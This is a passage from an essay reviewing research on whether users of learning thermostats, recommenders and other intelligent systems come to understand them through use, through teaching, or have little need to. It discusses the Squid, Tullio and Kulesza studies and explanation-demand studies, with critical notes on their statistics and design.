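| 35p (highest) | 13.4°C | 16.1°C |

The target changes most at 35p, where it rises by 2.7 degrees, compared with 1.6 at 20p, the price at which she made the request. If she asks for 20 degrees at 20p a second time, the target at that price rises only to 19.2, and a third request raises it to 19.4, because the model's uncertainty about its line shrinks as it gets more data. A user who watched only the temperature might reasonably conclude that Squid was partly ignoring her requests.

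### What Squid's users understood

The researchers interviewed the households after the normal phase, for 49 minutes on average, and again at the end. They found no evidence that anyone had a wrong model of the learning feature, such as the time-of-day theory that some SmartThermo users held, but 18 people are too few to show that such theories are rare. People generally understood that Squid lowered the temperature when energy was expensive and that it learned from their adjustments. One participant, Simone, also explained that each profile learned separately, so a weekday adjustment would carry over to other weekdays but the weekend needed its own. Her partner Theo had been unsure about this.

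Two others, Wiola and Naadir, noticed that the model was a straight line and objected that the temperature should follow a curve or level off at some minimum. To make this criticism, they had to understand the chart and compare it with how they wanted their kitchen heated, which is decent evidence that they had a structural mental model of the system.

On the other hand, McAreavey and colleagues found no particular evidence that people understood how the model updated. Simone wondered how Squid could have worked out that she would want twenty-something degrees if energy were free, since she always picked 19. Sam asked the same thing, because he had never set it to 22 or 23 either. Squid's default line predicts 18.9 degrees at the average price of 12.5p and 22 degrees when the price is zero. Someone who asks for 19 at the average price is therefore agreeing with the default, so Squid had little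 evidence against its starting figure of 22. To see this, a person would need to know about the default and about extending the line to a price nobody had paid.

People also tended to forget that they were teaching the system. Theo said that when you adjust the temperature "in the moment", you don't realize the change will also apply later. SmartThermo's button had at least reminded people of this, but Squid's was labelled only "Save".

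There may not have been much updating to observe. Households averaged 31 adjustments in the first three weeks, or about six for each of the five lines. *In pursuit of thermal comfort* (Vasalou, Gauthier and colleagues, 2024) reports that in pilot tests each line needed four or five adjustments at different prices before it reflected a user's preferences. So some lines had probably only just finished adapting when the researchers asked about them.

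### Reading the charts

Squid's interface showed the same information in several places, but participants didn't notice the repetition. Each profile's page had a chart of the line, with the temperature for free energy and a gauge of price sensitivity above it. These two values are the line's starting height and slope, but no participant connected them with the chart. That page linked to a more detailed explanation page with four charts. One showed the same line with a shaded band around it, and another matched a chart of coming prices and temperatures that people could open from their weekly schedule. Nobody recognized either chart as one they had seen elsewhere.

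The shaded band was a confidence region, which shows how far the true value might be from the line. Many people misread it. Barış took it for a safety zone that temperatures should stay inside, and Maya thought it was their comfort zone, bounded by the lowest and highest temperatures they wanted. A few people did better. Naadir was surprised that the band was almost ten degrees wide in one place, and Mara understood that it showed how confident the system was.

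The gauge confused people as well. It had four blue-green segments in the middle and a red one at each end. The left red segment meant the user was choosing higher temperatures when energy was more expensive, and the right one meant she was unusually sensitive to price. Maya wasn't sure which end was which, and Barış thought the left one meant they were keeping the place cold. Carrie, though, worked out that her needle had gone into the red because she had chosen a low temperature one evening when energy was cheap.

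After the first phase, participants ranked six parts of the app by how much they had used them. Five couples ranked them jointly and eight people did so alone, which gave 13 rankings:

| Part of the app | What people could do there | Mean rank (6 = most used) |
|---|---|---|
| Main control panel | Set the temperature, switch modes | 6.00 |
| Weekly schedule | Change when each profile applied | 4.08 |
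| Profile page | See the line and gauge, reset a profile | 3.15 |
| Chart of coming prices and temperatures | Look only | 2.31 |
| Log of events | Look only | 2.15 |
| Detailed explanation page | Look only | 1.46 |

The ranking depends less on what people could learn from each screen than on what they could do there and how easily they could find it. Most people still understood how price affected the temperature, and they evidently had not learned this from the page designed to explain it. This fits well with the view that people learn a system's logic by using it. They apparently learned from screens they were visiting anyway, such as the control panel, which displayed the current price near the target temperature.

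The low score may also be due as much to the tablet as to the explanations. Squid's designers meant people to step through their past adjustments and watch all four charts change together, so that they could see one request alter the two parameters, then the line, then the day's temperatures. This display was the best suited to teaching the update rule, but it worked worst on the tablet, because the 8.7-inch screen was too small to show all four charts at once and people had to scroll between them.

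### When people had a reason to look

In the second phase, every participant named the log and the profile page among the parts they used most. Several put the log first, though it had ranked second to last in the first phase. The detailed explanation page stayed near the bottom.

Maya is the clearest example of how a display can help someone who needs an answer. She noticed that the temperature was around 15 degrees, which she would not normally choose, and suspected tampering. She then checked the chart on the profile page, saw that the model would set 15 degrees at a price of about 30p (the default line gives 14.65), and decided that Squid was working properly. She had used the model to predict what the system should do and compared the prediction with what it had done. People with only a functional model could not have made this check.

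Others relied on rules of thumb. Klara once concluded that something was wrong just because the needle was in the red, whereas Carrie and Maya realized that their own adjustments could put it there. People often used the log only to look for changes they hadn't made, and ignored the information about the model in its entries.

Before the second phase, the researchers gave each household another 30-minute training session, showing them how to find tampering in the log and undo its effects by resetting a profile. They also offered a £10 voucher for each incident a household diagnosed correctly. The households' interest in the second phase therefore should not be treated as curiosity that had developed by itself over the weeks. The second phase shows that people will consult a display when they have a question it can answer and someone has pointed them to it.

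The second phase was also a poor time to learn how the model updated. Households reset individual profiles about six times on average, compared with less than once in the first phase, and every reset restored the default line. They made fewer adjustments, even though the phase was a week longer. One participant, Ernesto, gave up training Squid because he expected to have to reset it again.

### How much of this came from use

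Squid's users had help learning how it worked. They began with 30 minutes of training, followed by four one-minute tip videos (which several people never watched) and a 15-minute online check-in each week. According to Vasalou and colleagues, the first session had people set temperatures while looking at the price, examine how Squid had changed the temperature in response, and judge the slope of their own line. The main thing participants later described correctly was the relationship between price and temperature. They didn't understand the update rule, which the training seems to have covered much less.

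We can't tell whether anyone understood Squid better after three weeks of use than after the first half hour, because McAreavey and colleagues did not test people straight after the training. Kulesza and colleagues had run such a test with their radio program.

McAreavey and colleagues checked whether people using Squid chose lower temperatures when the price was higher, and found no statistically significant sign of it for any of them. Participants weren't really paying these prices, and Klara said she had forgotten about them completely. But if someone asks for about the same temperature whatever the price, Squid's line gradually flattens until price hardly affects the temperature it sets. That person could then accurately say that their system keeps the room at roughly the temperature they like. Many people went on describing a system that turned the heating down when energy got expensive,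 which is how Squid worked when it arrived.

Vasalou and colleagues noticed the same problem when they analyzed the first three weeks of the deployment, including an eleventh household that didn't finish the study. People were not always aware of how their own adjustments had changed Squid. Sam had tried out conflicting temperatures, like 7 and 18 degrees, without realizing that he was training the model, and then worried that the system was unstable. Hayford changed his settings precisely according to the price and was disappointed that Squid didn't copy him as precisely.

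The two papers even interpret the same remark differently. Ernesto described Squid as a kind of negotiation, in which the system lowers the temperature to save money, he tells it when the room is too cold, and they reach an agreement. McAreavey and colleagues quote this as an accurate explanation of the model, while Vasalou and colleagues quote it to show that users could overlook how tightly they were controlling the system. Both readings are fair, because Ernesto was right about how Squid works in general, but he had settled on his family's usual temperature, which would have left his own Squid little room to adjust it.

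The participants were also unusually well placed to understand a chart. The researchers recruited all but one of the households through their personal networks. All but one of the participants had been to college or university, and all described themselves as confident with technology. Couples were often interviewed together, so the 18 people don't amount to 18 independent tests. Simone, for example, began her good account of the profiles by agreeing with what Theo had just said.

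There was no comparison group, either. McAreavey and colleagues compare their results with SmartThermo's and suggest that Squid's design may have helped, but they acknowledge that the two studies can't settle the reason for the difference. Squid had separate profiles, more displays and probably a more educated set of users, and it came with a lesson. Any of these could explain why nobody believed in the time-of-day theory. (The profiles may have helped simply by giving time of day an obvious place of its own in the system.)

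It isn't certain which displays people looked at. The app recorded every page visit, but the researchers accidentally mixed their own visits into the data and couldn't use it. The rankings therefore depend on what people remembered about three weeks of use, and someone who glanced at the log every morning may not have counted that as using it.

The SmartThermo study probably offers better evidence on this point. Its users had real money at stake and no reported lesson in how the system worked, and most of those with an opinion still identified price as the main input. But this was fairly easy to identify, because the app displayed price throughout and people had joined a study about changing energy prices. It also answers only the first of the four questions that Tullio and colleagues asked office workers in their 2007 study. Users of both thermostats struggled with the third question, how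 the system combines its inputs.

### A heating system that explained very little

An earlier deployment gives some idea of what people can learn without a lesson or much explanation. For *Living with an autonomous spatiotemporal home heating system*, Kruusimagi, Sharples and Robinson (2017) put electric heaters and motion sensors in three homes, with five occupants in all, from February to July 2015. The software estimated how likely each room was to be occupied in every ten-minute period of the day. It then drew up a heating schedule for each room and day of the week, and warmed the rooms in advance. People could change the temperature through a phone app.

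Kruusimagi and colleagues told participants little about the automation because they wanted to see whether people would work it out. One or two weeks after the system was installed, participants drew a diagram of how they thought it worked, which they could revise about two months in and again at the end. In two homes, the app graphed each room's temperature over the past two hours and its forecast temperature for the next two. The third home's app showed only the current temperature. The researchers expected the graph to help because it showed what the system would do next.

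The graph made little difference. The best account of the system came from a man who lived alone and had the graph. He correctly said the system was trying to work out when he was usually in each room, but he had learned this from its mistakes. He often worked late in his lounge, and after he stopped doing so, the heating there would still come on at two in the morning. A couple who also had the graph thought the heaters only followed instructions given through the app.

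The remaining couple, who had no graph, believed the system only maintained the temperature they set. When they came home to find every heater on, they attributed it to chance or a fault. They realized that the system detected where they were, because it notified them whenever someone was in a room unexpectedly, but they didn't connect this with the heating schedule. At the end, the interviewer told all the participants that a computer had also been controlling when the heating came on, and asked how they thought it did so. The man who lived alone mentioned motion. The two couples guessed that it had learned from their temperature settings or the comfort ratings they entered in the app.

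After about five months, one person in five had identified the main rule. Kruusimagi and colleagues are optimistic about this result. They conclude that people can work out what an automated system is doing without being told, although they add that the resulting mental models were often inaccurate or incomplete. Three homes are too few to show that the graph was useless, and the app never explained that the graph was a forecast. The couple who had the graph also lived in a flat that stayed warm with little heating, so they rarely saw the system do anything.

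The man on his own and the couple with no graph both noticed heaters coming on when they shouldn't have. He could connect this to a recent change in his routine, but the couple had nothing to connect it to. Maya was just as surprised by her 15 degrees, and she had a chart that explained it. An unexpected temperature gives people a reason to ask how a system works, but they still need a way to find the answer. The Nest owners whom Yang and Newman studied had the same difficulty. According to Vasalou and colleagues, many of them couldn't always tell what effect they had had on the thermostat.

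The man in the couple with the graph had once tried to switch off the automatic heating. At the end of the study, he said he might have trusted it to turn itself on when needed if he had known exactly how it worked.

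## The case that understanding has to be taught

On the view that understanding has to be taught, users pick up habits from a system, and often a fair idea of what it responds to, but they rarely work out how it turns those inputs into a decision. A theory they form without help also tends to stick, whether or not it is right. Kruusimagi and colleagues could have explained their heating system to the people living with it in a few minutes, and someone who holds this view would have done so on the first day.

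Two field deployments give this view most of its support. In one, from 2007, office workers saw a system's output for weeks and hardly revised their theories about how it worked. In the other, from 2012, a 15-minute lesson on a music recommender improved users' understanding of it, but five days of using it did not.

### The screens outside the managers' doors

Tullio and colleagues studied the four managers' door screens for six weeks. The system behind the screens had already spent three months learning, by prompting each manager once an hour to say how interruptible she was and matching her answers to what her computer detected at the time, such as typing, talking and which windows were open. Each screen showed a solid color above its red-to-green scale. Yellow, in the middle, meant the system couldn't predict either way.

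Nine of the managers' staff joined the study, and one left after two weeks because work was too hectic. The other eight worked in two groups, in buildings about a block apart. One group's screens showed only the color and the scale, while the other's also showed up to three of the features that had contributed most to the current estimate, each with a small icon. Tullio and colleagues expected everyone's mental model to change with experience, and the people who saw the features to end up with more accurate ones.

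People named fewer inputs as the weeks went by. In the last week they mentioned, on average, only 1.75 of the inputs they had named in the first. But the number of correct inputs they named barely changed, from 2.1 in the first week to 2.0 in the last. People who saw the features did no better than people who didn't.

Users often ruled out an input for reasons that had little to do with what the screen displayed. One person guessed correctly that the system had no camera, reasoning that a camera would be "too Big Brother". Another had a conversation in her manager's office, saw no change on the screen afterwards and concluded that the system wasn't listening. Her test was sensible but its result was misleading, because the system did use talking as an input. When a system weighs several inputs together, changing one may not visibly change the output.

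Some people did learn about inputs from the display, but nearly every input that a person learned this way one week, except sound, was missing from their account the next. The forgotten inputs included keyboard activity, the window in use and nearby wireless access points. Tullio and colleagues suggest that people may need far more exposure to remember technical inputs like these than to remember familiar things such as conversations and calendars.

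### Four theories that hardly moved

The staff's theories of how the system combined its inputs changed even less. The eight people held four kinds of theory, and they mostly kept the same one from interview to interview:

| Theory | How the system was supposed to work | Holders who saw the features | Holders who saw only the color |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | It asks a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the manager is on the phone | 1 | 1 |
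| Ranked activities | It works out what the manager is doing and how important that is | 1 | 1 |
| Comparison with the past | It compares the current activity with levels recorded during training | 1 | 2 |
| Manual control | The manager sets the color herself | 1 | 0 |

The third theory was the closest to the truth, and two of the three people who held it had never seen the features. When people revised a theory, they usually patched it by adding an input, removing one or inventing a special case. For example, someone who saw a screen flicker between colors decided that the system must have a "confused" state.

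The participant who believed that the manager set the screen's color by hand kept that belief throughout the study. When the interviewer asked why the screen might be red while the manager was free, the participant suggested that the manager had finished her work but "hadn't hit the key". The features on the screen should have counted against this theory, since a manager choosing a color by hand doesn't need a keyboard sensor. But the participant took them as the manager's reasons for her choice, given to help visitors decide whether to respect it.

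The belief had some basis. This person doubted that a computer could judge whether somebody was free, and managers had reported their own interruptibility during the training period. The researchers had also based the screen on ceramic tags that still hung on the office doors. The tags were red on one side and green on the other, and people turned them over by hand, so anyone who knew them could easily assume the screen worked the same way.

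### Cognitive lockup

Tullio and colleagues considered an explanation that Moray had proposed in 1987. According to Moray, expert operators build a reduced mental model of a machine that accounts for most of what they see, in which several inputs may merge into a single idea. After long experience, they trust this model so much that they explain faults in its terms instead of rethinking the model, which Moray called cognitive lockup.

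Moray's account describes the believer in manual control well, but Tullio and colleagues were not convinced that it applied to their participants. Moray had in mind experts who know how a system normally behaves, whereas several of the office workers said at the end that they had little confidence in their own theories. People can evidently keep a theory for weeks without being sure of it, perhaps because they have not found a better one.

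The researchers thought the screens might have given information at too low a level. The screens listed inputs without showing how they related to each other or to the three months of training. A person could read "talking detected" every day without learning whether the system was following a rule or comparing the noise with an average. If this is right, the staff would not have learned this from weeks of watching, and a person or the display had to explain it.

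However, more information may not be enough for someone who already has a theory. *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026) cites work by Bauer and colleagues suggesting that people can process explanations in ways that confirm what they already believe, so their misconceptions persist. The user who believed in manual control interpreted the features on the screen in this way.

The study was a very weak test of whether explanations help. It compared four people with four others, in different buildings with different managers, so only an enormous benefit would have been visible. People also had limited reason to study the screens. Visitors said in only nine of the 43 surveys that they had relied on the display to decide whether to interrupt. The system couldn't detect whether a manager was in her office, and staff often complained about this in interviews, so they may well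 have stopped paying attention to the display. The study is evidence that people learn little from a display they glance at in a corridor, but it is weaker evidence that they can't learn from displays at all.

The study by Tullio and colleagues also offers some evidence that people can understand a system without being taught. More than half of the non-programmers described the system as using patterns or averages from the past, and one gave a decent lay account of a decision tree, a branching series of questions. But people's theories were stable, so those with good ones probably formed them early. Tullio and colleagues attribute the best theory to what its holders knew about the training period and to the gradual color scale. A few facts learned at the outset seem to have helped these people more than the following weeks of experience.

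### A fifteen-minute lesson

In their 2012 study, Kulesza and colleagues controlled what people learned at the outset. Their internet radio program, AuPair, had more than 36,000 songs by over 5,300 artists. Listeners started a station by naming an artist, and could then rate songs, say that one was too mellow, or tell the station to prefer or avoid music that matched a certain word. Only one of the 62 participants reported any familiarity with computer science. All of them had a 15-minute tutorial on the controls, and 30, chosen at random, had another 15 minutes on how AuPair selected songs.

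The extra lesson explained which properties of the sound AuPair measured, how it decided that two artists were similar, and which sources, such as music charts and Facebook pages, supplied its descriptive words. It also covered tf-idf ("term frequency-inverse document frequency"), a standard way of weighting words that gives a word more weight if people use it often about a particular artist and less if they use it about many artists. The inverse document frequency is usually the logarithm of the ratio of the total number of artists to the number the word describes.

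Suppose people call 1,000 of 5,300 artists "oldies" and only 20 of them "Merseybeat". The second part of the weight is then

log(5,300 ÷ 1,000) = 0.72 for "oldies" and log(5,300 ÷ 20) = 2.42 for "Merseybeat".

If both words come up equally often in writing about the Beatles, "Merseybeat" has more than three times the weight. A listener who knows the rule can predict that "krautrock" will steer a station better than "rock" without trying either.

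The taught group scored significantly higher on the comprehension test straight after the tutorial and again five days later. Neither group's average score changed significantly in between, so the taught group remembered the lesson for at least five days, and the untaught group did not catch up by using the program.

The untaught group did become more confident. After the tutorial they rated their certainty about how AuPair worked at 4.5 out of 7, compared with 5.6 in the taught group. By the fifth day they had risen to 5.25, and the taught group stood at 5.3. This is an argument for teaching people early, because someone who already feels sure has no reason to ask for a lesson. (Tullio's office workers stayed unsure for longer, possibly because an interviewer came back every week and made them explain the system again.)

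The lesson doesn't seem to have overwhelmed anyone, since the two groups reported similar mental effort. When participants were asked to pick adjectives for AuPair, the untaught group's complaints included "confusing" and "overwhelming", while the taught group was more likely to call it "simplistic" or "annoying". These choices suggest that the taught group understood the program well enough to find it irritating.

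### What the lesson did and didn't prove

The lesson may have matched the test too closely. The researchers chose its content by going through each action a user could take in AuPair and describing how the program would respond, and the test questions were also about which action to take. The taught group's scores still show that ordinary people can learn this material in 15 minutes and remember it for five days, which was not obvious beforehand. A harder test would have included situations that the lesson had not covered, to see whether people could reason from the principles.

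The study also had no comparison lesson. The taught group spent an extra 15 minutes thinking about AuPair with a researcher, and some of their advantage could have come from the added attention. A control group could have spent the same time learning about the history of internet radio. I doubt this would have closed the gap, because that lesson wouldn't have taught participants which word to type.

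A more serious limitation is that AuPair did not explain its decisions while people were using it. Listeners could look up what the program had recorded about a song, but only the lesson described its reasoning. People who think users learn through use mean systems that show their reasons as they run, as Squid did with its charts. They could accept the whole result and say that people learned nothing from five days with a fairly opaque program because it showed them little. Kulesza and colleagues themselves mention earlier work on gesture-recognition systems, in which people did learn the most important aspects of how the system worked through repeated use.

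It is less clear that the lesson made anyone's radio better. The taught group were not significantly more satisfied with their playlists, and people's final test scores did not predict satisfaction. But people whose scores rose most over the five days were more likely to say that adjusting AuPair had been worth the effort (p = .041). They were also somewhat more satisfied (p = .053). If there were no real connection, a link at least this strong would still appear about 5.3% of the time, and researchers conventionally ask for less than 5%. Kulesza and colleagues call this link marginal in their results section, but in their conclusion they write, without that qualification, that improvement predicted satisfaction.

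Even the marginal version deserves caution, because improvement accounted for only about 6% of the variation in satisfaction. The paper's main table reports nine tests of this kind, four of them significant, but three of those four have p-values between .03 and .05 and would not remain significant after a standard correction for nine tests. The change in score is also a noisy measure, because switching one fully confident answer from wrong to right raises a person's score by 8 points. Since neither group's average changed significantly, some of the apparent improvement was probably due to chance.

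In the taught group, people who made more adjustments to AuPair also tended to improve more (a correlation of .39), while the untaught group showed no such relationship (.01). This difference would be important if it held up. Perhaps the lesson gave people a framework for learning from their later use of the system, which would mean that teaching and use work best together. But with about 30 people in each group, a difference this large between two correlations would arise by chance roughly one time in eight.

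Kulesza and colleagues also measured people's general confidence with computers. It rose for 22 of the 30 taught participants and 16 of the 32 untaught ones. They report a significant effect, but they compared the taught group with an even split rather than with the untaught group. Comparing the two groups directly gives a p-value of about .06.

### Explanations that do the teaching

Few people who buy a thermostat get a lesson from a researcher, so if understanding has to be taught, most of the teaching will have to come from the system or its packaging. Laboratory studies show that written explanations can provide some of it. In *Why and Why Not Explanations Improve the Intelligibility of Context-Aware Intelligent Systems* (2009), Lim, Dey and Avrahami showed people examples of a system's decisions with explanations and then tested them. People who read why the system had behaved as it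 did understood it better than people who read why it hadn't done something else.

In their 2013 laboratory study, Kulesza and colleagues asked how much an explanation should include. Their music recommender first searched about 200,000 listeners for the 15 whose tastes were closest to the participant's, and took artists from their collections. Then 100 decision trees, each built from a different random selection of songs, voted on whether the participant would like a particular song. The researchers wrote four sets of paper explanations, which differed in how sound and how complete they were. The least sound set reduced the vote for each song to a single feature, such as loudness.

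The researchers expected the middling set of explanations to work best, because the fullest set looked like too much to read. But people with the fullest and most accurate explanations got three of the top four scores, and only they could correctly describe how the program chose songs. Accurate but partial explanations produced some of the worst mental models. People given complete but oversimplified explanations did fairly well but distrusted them. One couldn't understand why the sheet kept giving loudness as the reason and never mentioned energy "or like, anything else". The study had 17 people in four groups, so the results only hint at which mix of completeness and accuracy is best.

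The study's account of what people read is probably more useful. Participants looked at the sheet about the current song nearly every time, but rarely at the flowchart that showed how the whole recommender worked. Yet half of the people who referred to the flowchart went on to describe the process correctly, a higher share than for any other sheet. Squid's users similarly neglected the page with the most detailed explanation. Left to themselves, people seem to choose explanations of single decisions over explanations of the system. A lesson gets around this by showing them how the system works.

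Even good sheets left gaps in participants' understanding. All of them had a complete list of the information the recommender used, but every one of them at some point thought it used something else, such as the tone of the singer's voice. One woman had read the list several times when she asked whether the computer used lyrics. After reading the list again, she decided that it probably didn't.

People can't put that sort of question to a sheet of paper, but they can put it to a chatbot. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Explanations*, tested whether this helps. They showed 60 people pictures that three image-recognition models had all labeled identically, together with explanations of which parts of each picture had mattered to each model. The task was to pick the model that would be most accurate on new pictures. A model that relies on several distinctive parts of an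 animal is a better bet than one that relies on the background, so someone who understood the explanations could choose well. Participants did the task, spent about 15 minutes in one of three ways, and did it again:

| What people did in between | Correct choices before | Correct choices after |
|---|---|---|
| Reread the explanations | 45% | 47% |
| Asked a general-purpose chatbot about them | 46% | 54% |
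| Asked a chatbot trained to discuss them | 46% | 67% |

Guessing among three models would give 33% accuracy. Another 15 minutes with the same explanations barely helped people, but being able to ask questions about them helped a good deal. This may be because the explanations assumed knowledge that some people lacked. Of the 358 questions people asked, 87 were about basics, such as what a deep learning model is.

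The study has several limitations. The participants were also divided among four explanation methods, so each combination had only five people. The researchers picked pictures for which the better model had the more sensible explanation, which isn't always the case in practice. Everyone took the second test straight after the conversation, so we don't know what they would have remembered a week later. When three people checked a sample of the better chatbot's answers, they judged about five in six to be factually correct.

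*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He and Aishwarya, 2025) reports an experiment in which people understood an AI system better after using a conversational interface than after using a dashboard of explanations. But both groups relied on the system too much, and conversations run by a large language model made this worse.

### Why the first week matters

If theories are hard to change once they have formed, it makes sense to teach people before they form one. The best evidence for this comes from an experiment with 110 students in *On the Importance of User Backgrounds and Impressions* (Nourani, Roy and colleagues, 2022). The students checked whether cooks in 30 videos were following a list of kitchen rules, such as cutting carrots only on rectangular boards, using a system that searched the videos for particular actions and objects.

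Four of the rules involved things the system recognized well, and four involved things it tended to miss or misidentify. A ninth rule was an attention check. About half the students started with the rules about things the system recognized well, and the rest started with the other four. In each group, only some students saw explanations of the system's answers.

All the students worked through the same rules with the same system, but the order affected what they believed at the end. Students who saw the system's weaknesses first underestimated its strengths, but made fewer mistakes about the rules, probably because they checked the videos themselves. Students who saw the strengths first judged them more accurately, but relied on the system too much and made more mistakes. Psychologists call this anchoring, in which later judgments stay close to an early impression.

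Explanations neither removed the effect nor made students better at predicting the system's output. Students with and without explanations both got about 60% of these predictions right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Those with explanations were more confident in their answers.

A thermostat's owner can't choose what happens in her first week. If the feverish guest arrives on day two, she may decide that the thermostat is erratic, but if he arrives in the third month, she may attribute the same hot nights to him. Nourani and colleagues therefore recommend a guided introduction in which designers choose the first examples, mostly successes with an occasional error that is explained. This is plausible, but they didn't test it. Their students also spent only about 20 minutes on the task, and an impression that lasts 20 minutes might not last a winter. Tullio's study of door screens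 suggests that some impressions do last for weeks, although it measured beliefs about how a system works, while Nourani's experiment measured beliefs about how good a system is.

### Learning without a lesson

People can learn some things about a system from practice if they get quick feedback on how well they are doing. In the speech-translation experiment by Han and colleagues, 45 people worked through 16 French passages and decided which machine-translated sentences to send to a professional. Each passage was worth up to 12 points. Every request reduced the reward, and missing a critical error lost them six points. Their scores improved as they went along, although nobody had taught them how the translator worked.

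The 13 people with only basic French tended to score worse over time, because they protected themselves by requesting more translations than they needed. Practice seems to help only people who know enough to recognize a mistake. Those who did improve relied mostly on visible signs of trouble, such as an incomplete sentence. They found it hardest to spot errors connected with the topic, although the translator was noticeably worse at sport than at science.

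Participants did learn, but they learned where the system fails, not how it works, and practice may not explain all of their improvement. Two thirds of them also saw either a transcript of the French or highlighting on the likely errors, and the overall trend includes their results. Still, the experiment gave people feedback on their decisions, which most deployments don't. AuPair's listeners never found out what the best action would have been, and a visitor to a manager's office might see a green light, knock, and never learn whether she had been welcome.

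### A lesson that may have backfired

*From Use to Oversight* tested a lesson similar to the 2012 one on a newer kind of system, a writing assistant that used a large language model to suggest the next sentence. The 48 participants knew little about such tools. Half watched a four-minute video about how to use the assistant. The other half watched a nine-minute video that also explained how it produced and filtered its suggestions.

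After the lesson, the second group did better on three questions about how the assistant worked. Only their video had covered the answers, so the lesson matched the test even more closely than it did with AuPair. Everyone then had up to 20 minutes to write a cover letter. The researchers had put a grammar or spelling mistake in two of every five suggestions, and they predicted that people who understood the assistant would let fewer of these mistakes through.

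Instead, the taught group accepted more of the faulty suggestions relative to the length of their letters, and their finished letters had more errors. The two groups did not differ significantly in how often they requested, accepted or edited suggestions overall, and their letters were otherwise about equally good. The researchers tentatively suggest that the explanation made the assistant seem more competent, so people trusted it more than they should have.

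I wouldn't put much weight on the reversal itself. English was the first language of 67% of the untaught group and only 42% of the taught group. The researchers found no sign that this accounted for the result, but with 48 people they could easily have missed an effect. Their pilot study, with eight people, found the opposite, with errors in 22% of the suggestions that untaught users accepted, compared with 11% for taught users.

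But the experiment does show that people can learn how a system works without using it any better. Listeners who knew how AuPair weighted words knew which word to type. The writing assistant's users, who had all noticed that its suggestions contained spelling mistakes, had to catch those mistakes, and knowing how a language model comes up with a sentence is not much help with proofreading it.

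## The case that most people do not need to understand

People who hold the third view think that most everyday systems are like the writing assistant, and that knowing how they work is little help in using them. Reading an explanation takes time and attention, and a slightly better decision about something trivial is worth little. If none of the participants in a study can say after three weeks how their thermostat learns, they may have made a sensible choice not to find out, which economists call rational ignorance.

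### Counting the cost

An explanation is worth reading if the chance that it changes what someone does, multiplied by the value of that change, outweighs the time and effort of reading it. When a search engine offers a bad suggestion as a person types, she loses perhaps a second, because she ignores it and keeps typing. If an explanation takes five seconds to read, she loses four seconds overall by reading it, even if it's certain to save her from the bad suggestion.

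Understanding a thermostat can also take more time than it saves. Suppose Ana needs 15 seconds to open and read an explanation and 5 seconds to turn the dial. If one explanation in ten saves her a turn, she spends 15 seconds to save half a second on average. She could learn the thermostat's rule once instead, but a ten-minute lesson would have to save her 120 turns to make up for its length. At two turns a week, that would take more than a year.

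These figures are invented, and they measure only time. Including the discomfort of a single stifling night would change the result, so the argument is strongest for systems whose mistakes are minor and easy to undo.

Attention can matter more than time. *Less or More* (2025) tested explanations of a language model's recommendations on very small screens. Participants wanted to read and tap as little as possible, and some wanted explanations only when they had attention to spare. Twenty-three had trouble understanding the icons that made up some explanations. Twenty-four wanted more accurate recommendations in certain situations, which explanations could not provide.

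### Two weeks of diaries

The main evidence for this view is *Are Explanations Always Important?* (Bunt, Lount and Lauzon, 2012), a study of low-cost intelligent systems already in public use. Putnam and Conati (2019), in *Exploring the Need for Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, cite Google's search suggestions as an example of such a system. Bunt and colleagues first interviewed 21 people and found that a system could be comprehensible without providing explanations. The interviewees also tended to think that viewing an explanation would be more trouble than it was worth.

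People may say in an interview that they don't need explanations and still want them when a system puzzles them, so Bunt and colleagues followed up with a diary study. For two weeks, 14 people recorded their experiences with such systems in daily life. They wanted an explanation in only 7% of their entries.

The 7% is a share of diary entries, not of people. If each of the 14 participants had written one entry a day for two weeks, there would have been 196 entries, including about 14 in which someone wanted an explanation. Everyone could have wanted one explanation during the fortnight, or one person could have wanted one every day while the other 13 never did. In the first case, a system should have an explanation ready for everyone but keep it out of the way. Diaries also tend to overrepresent surprises, so the share of all encounters in which people wanted an explanation was probably even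 lower.

An earlier study by Bunt, McGrenere and Conati, *Understanding the Utility of Rationale in a Mixed-Initiative System for GUI Customization* (2007), had more mixed results. It compared two versions of a system that helped people customize a program's interface, only one of which provided a rationale. Many users wanted the rationale, and having it increased trust and made the system easier to understand and predict. Others neither wanted nor needed it. Bunt's group discusses both studies on the project page for the University of Manitoba's *Explanation Interfaces in Intelligent Interactive Systems* and concludes that the usefulness of explanations depends heavily on the context and the user, which is a weaker claim than the 7% figure alone might suggest.

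### Asking for explanations and reading them

Surveys suggest much greater demand for explanations. In *What Do End-Users Really Want?* (2022), 72.8% of respondents preferred more detailed explanations from an app that classifies stress. But *Identifying Explanation Needs* (2025) warns that people tend to say yes when researchers ask whether they want a particular explanation, because there seems to be no downside. Open questions have a different problem, because people have to imagine which explanations they might have wanted.

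In Putnam and Conati's pilot study, eight students received hints from a tutoring program and could press a button marked "Explain Hint". The button opened a menu where they could ask why the program had given the hint, ask how it had chosen the hint, ask for something else, or say they wanted no explanation. They chose the last option less than 20% of the time. But the program had no explanations to give, so the students were asking for something they would never have to read. They also responded to only about half of the hints, and the researchers had told them to try the button at least once.

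Some students never open the explanations a tutoring program offers. *Toward Personalized XAI* (2019) reports on six such users, who said either that the hints were clear enough or that they didn't want explanations. In *Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics* (2024), nine users in the control group never opened the explanations. Four saw no need, two wanted to concentrate on the problem, and three hadn't noticed the button.

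The last three matter for the argument because they didn't weigh up whether they needed an explanation. In a usage log, they would look the same as the four who saw no need. A second group in the same study received the first page of the explanation together with the hint, and looked at the explanations more. So some of the apparent lack of interest in explanations was due to where the designers had put them.

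### Learning about stress

People may also want explanations for reasons other than understanding the system. *Prediction for Retrospection* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a 25-day deployment of MindScope, a phone app that predicted its user's stress level, with 36 students at Korean universities. For the first ten days, the app asked them four times a day whether their stress was low, moderately high or high. Meanwhile, it recorded 29 measures from the phone, including movement, calls, background noise and the kinds of app they used. It then built a separate model for each student.

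For the next 15 days, the app sent students four predictions a day and asked them to confirm or correct each one, which they did 85% of the time. They spent five days with each of three displays:

| Display | What it showed with the prediction | Favorite of |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | Nothing | About 10% |
| Categories | Which of five areas, such as sleep or social activity, had mattered most | 27% |
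| Details | The five most important measures, such as using an app more than usual | 62% |

The last column comes from interviews with 34 of the students. They also rated both kinds of explanation as more useful than none, by a little under one point on a seven-point scale. Ratings for the two kinds did not differ significantly.

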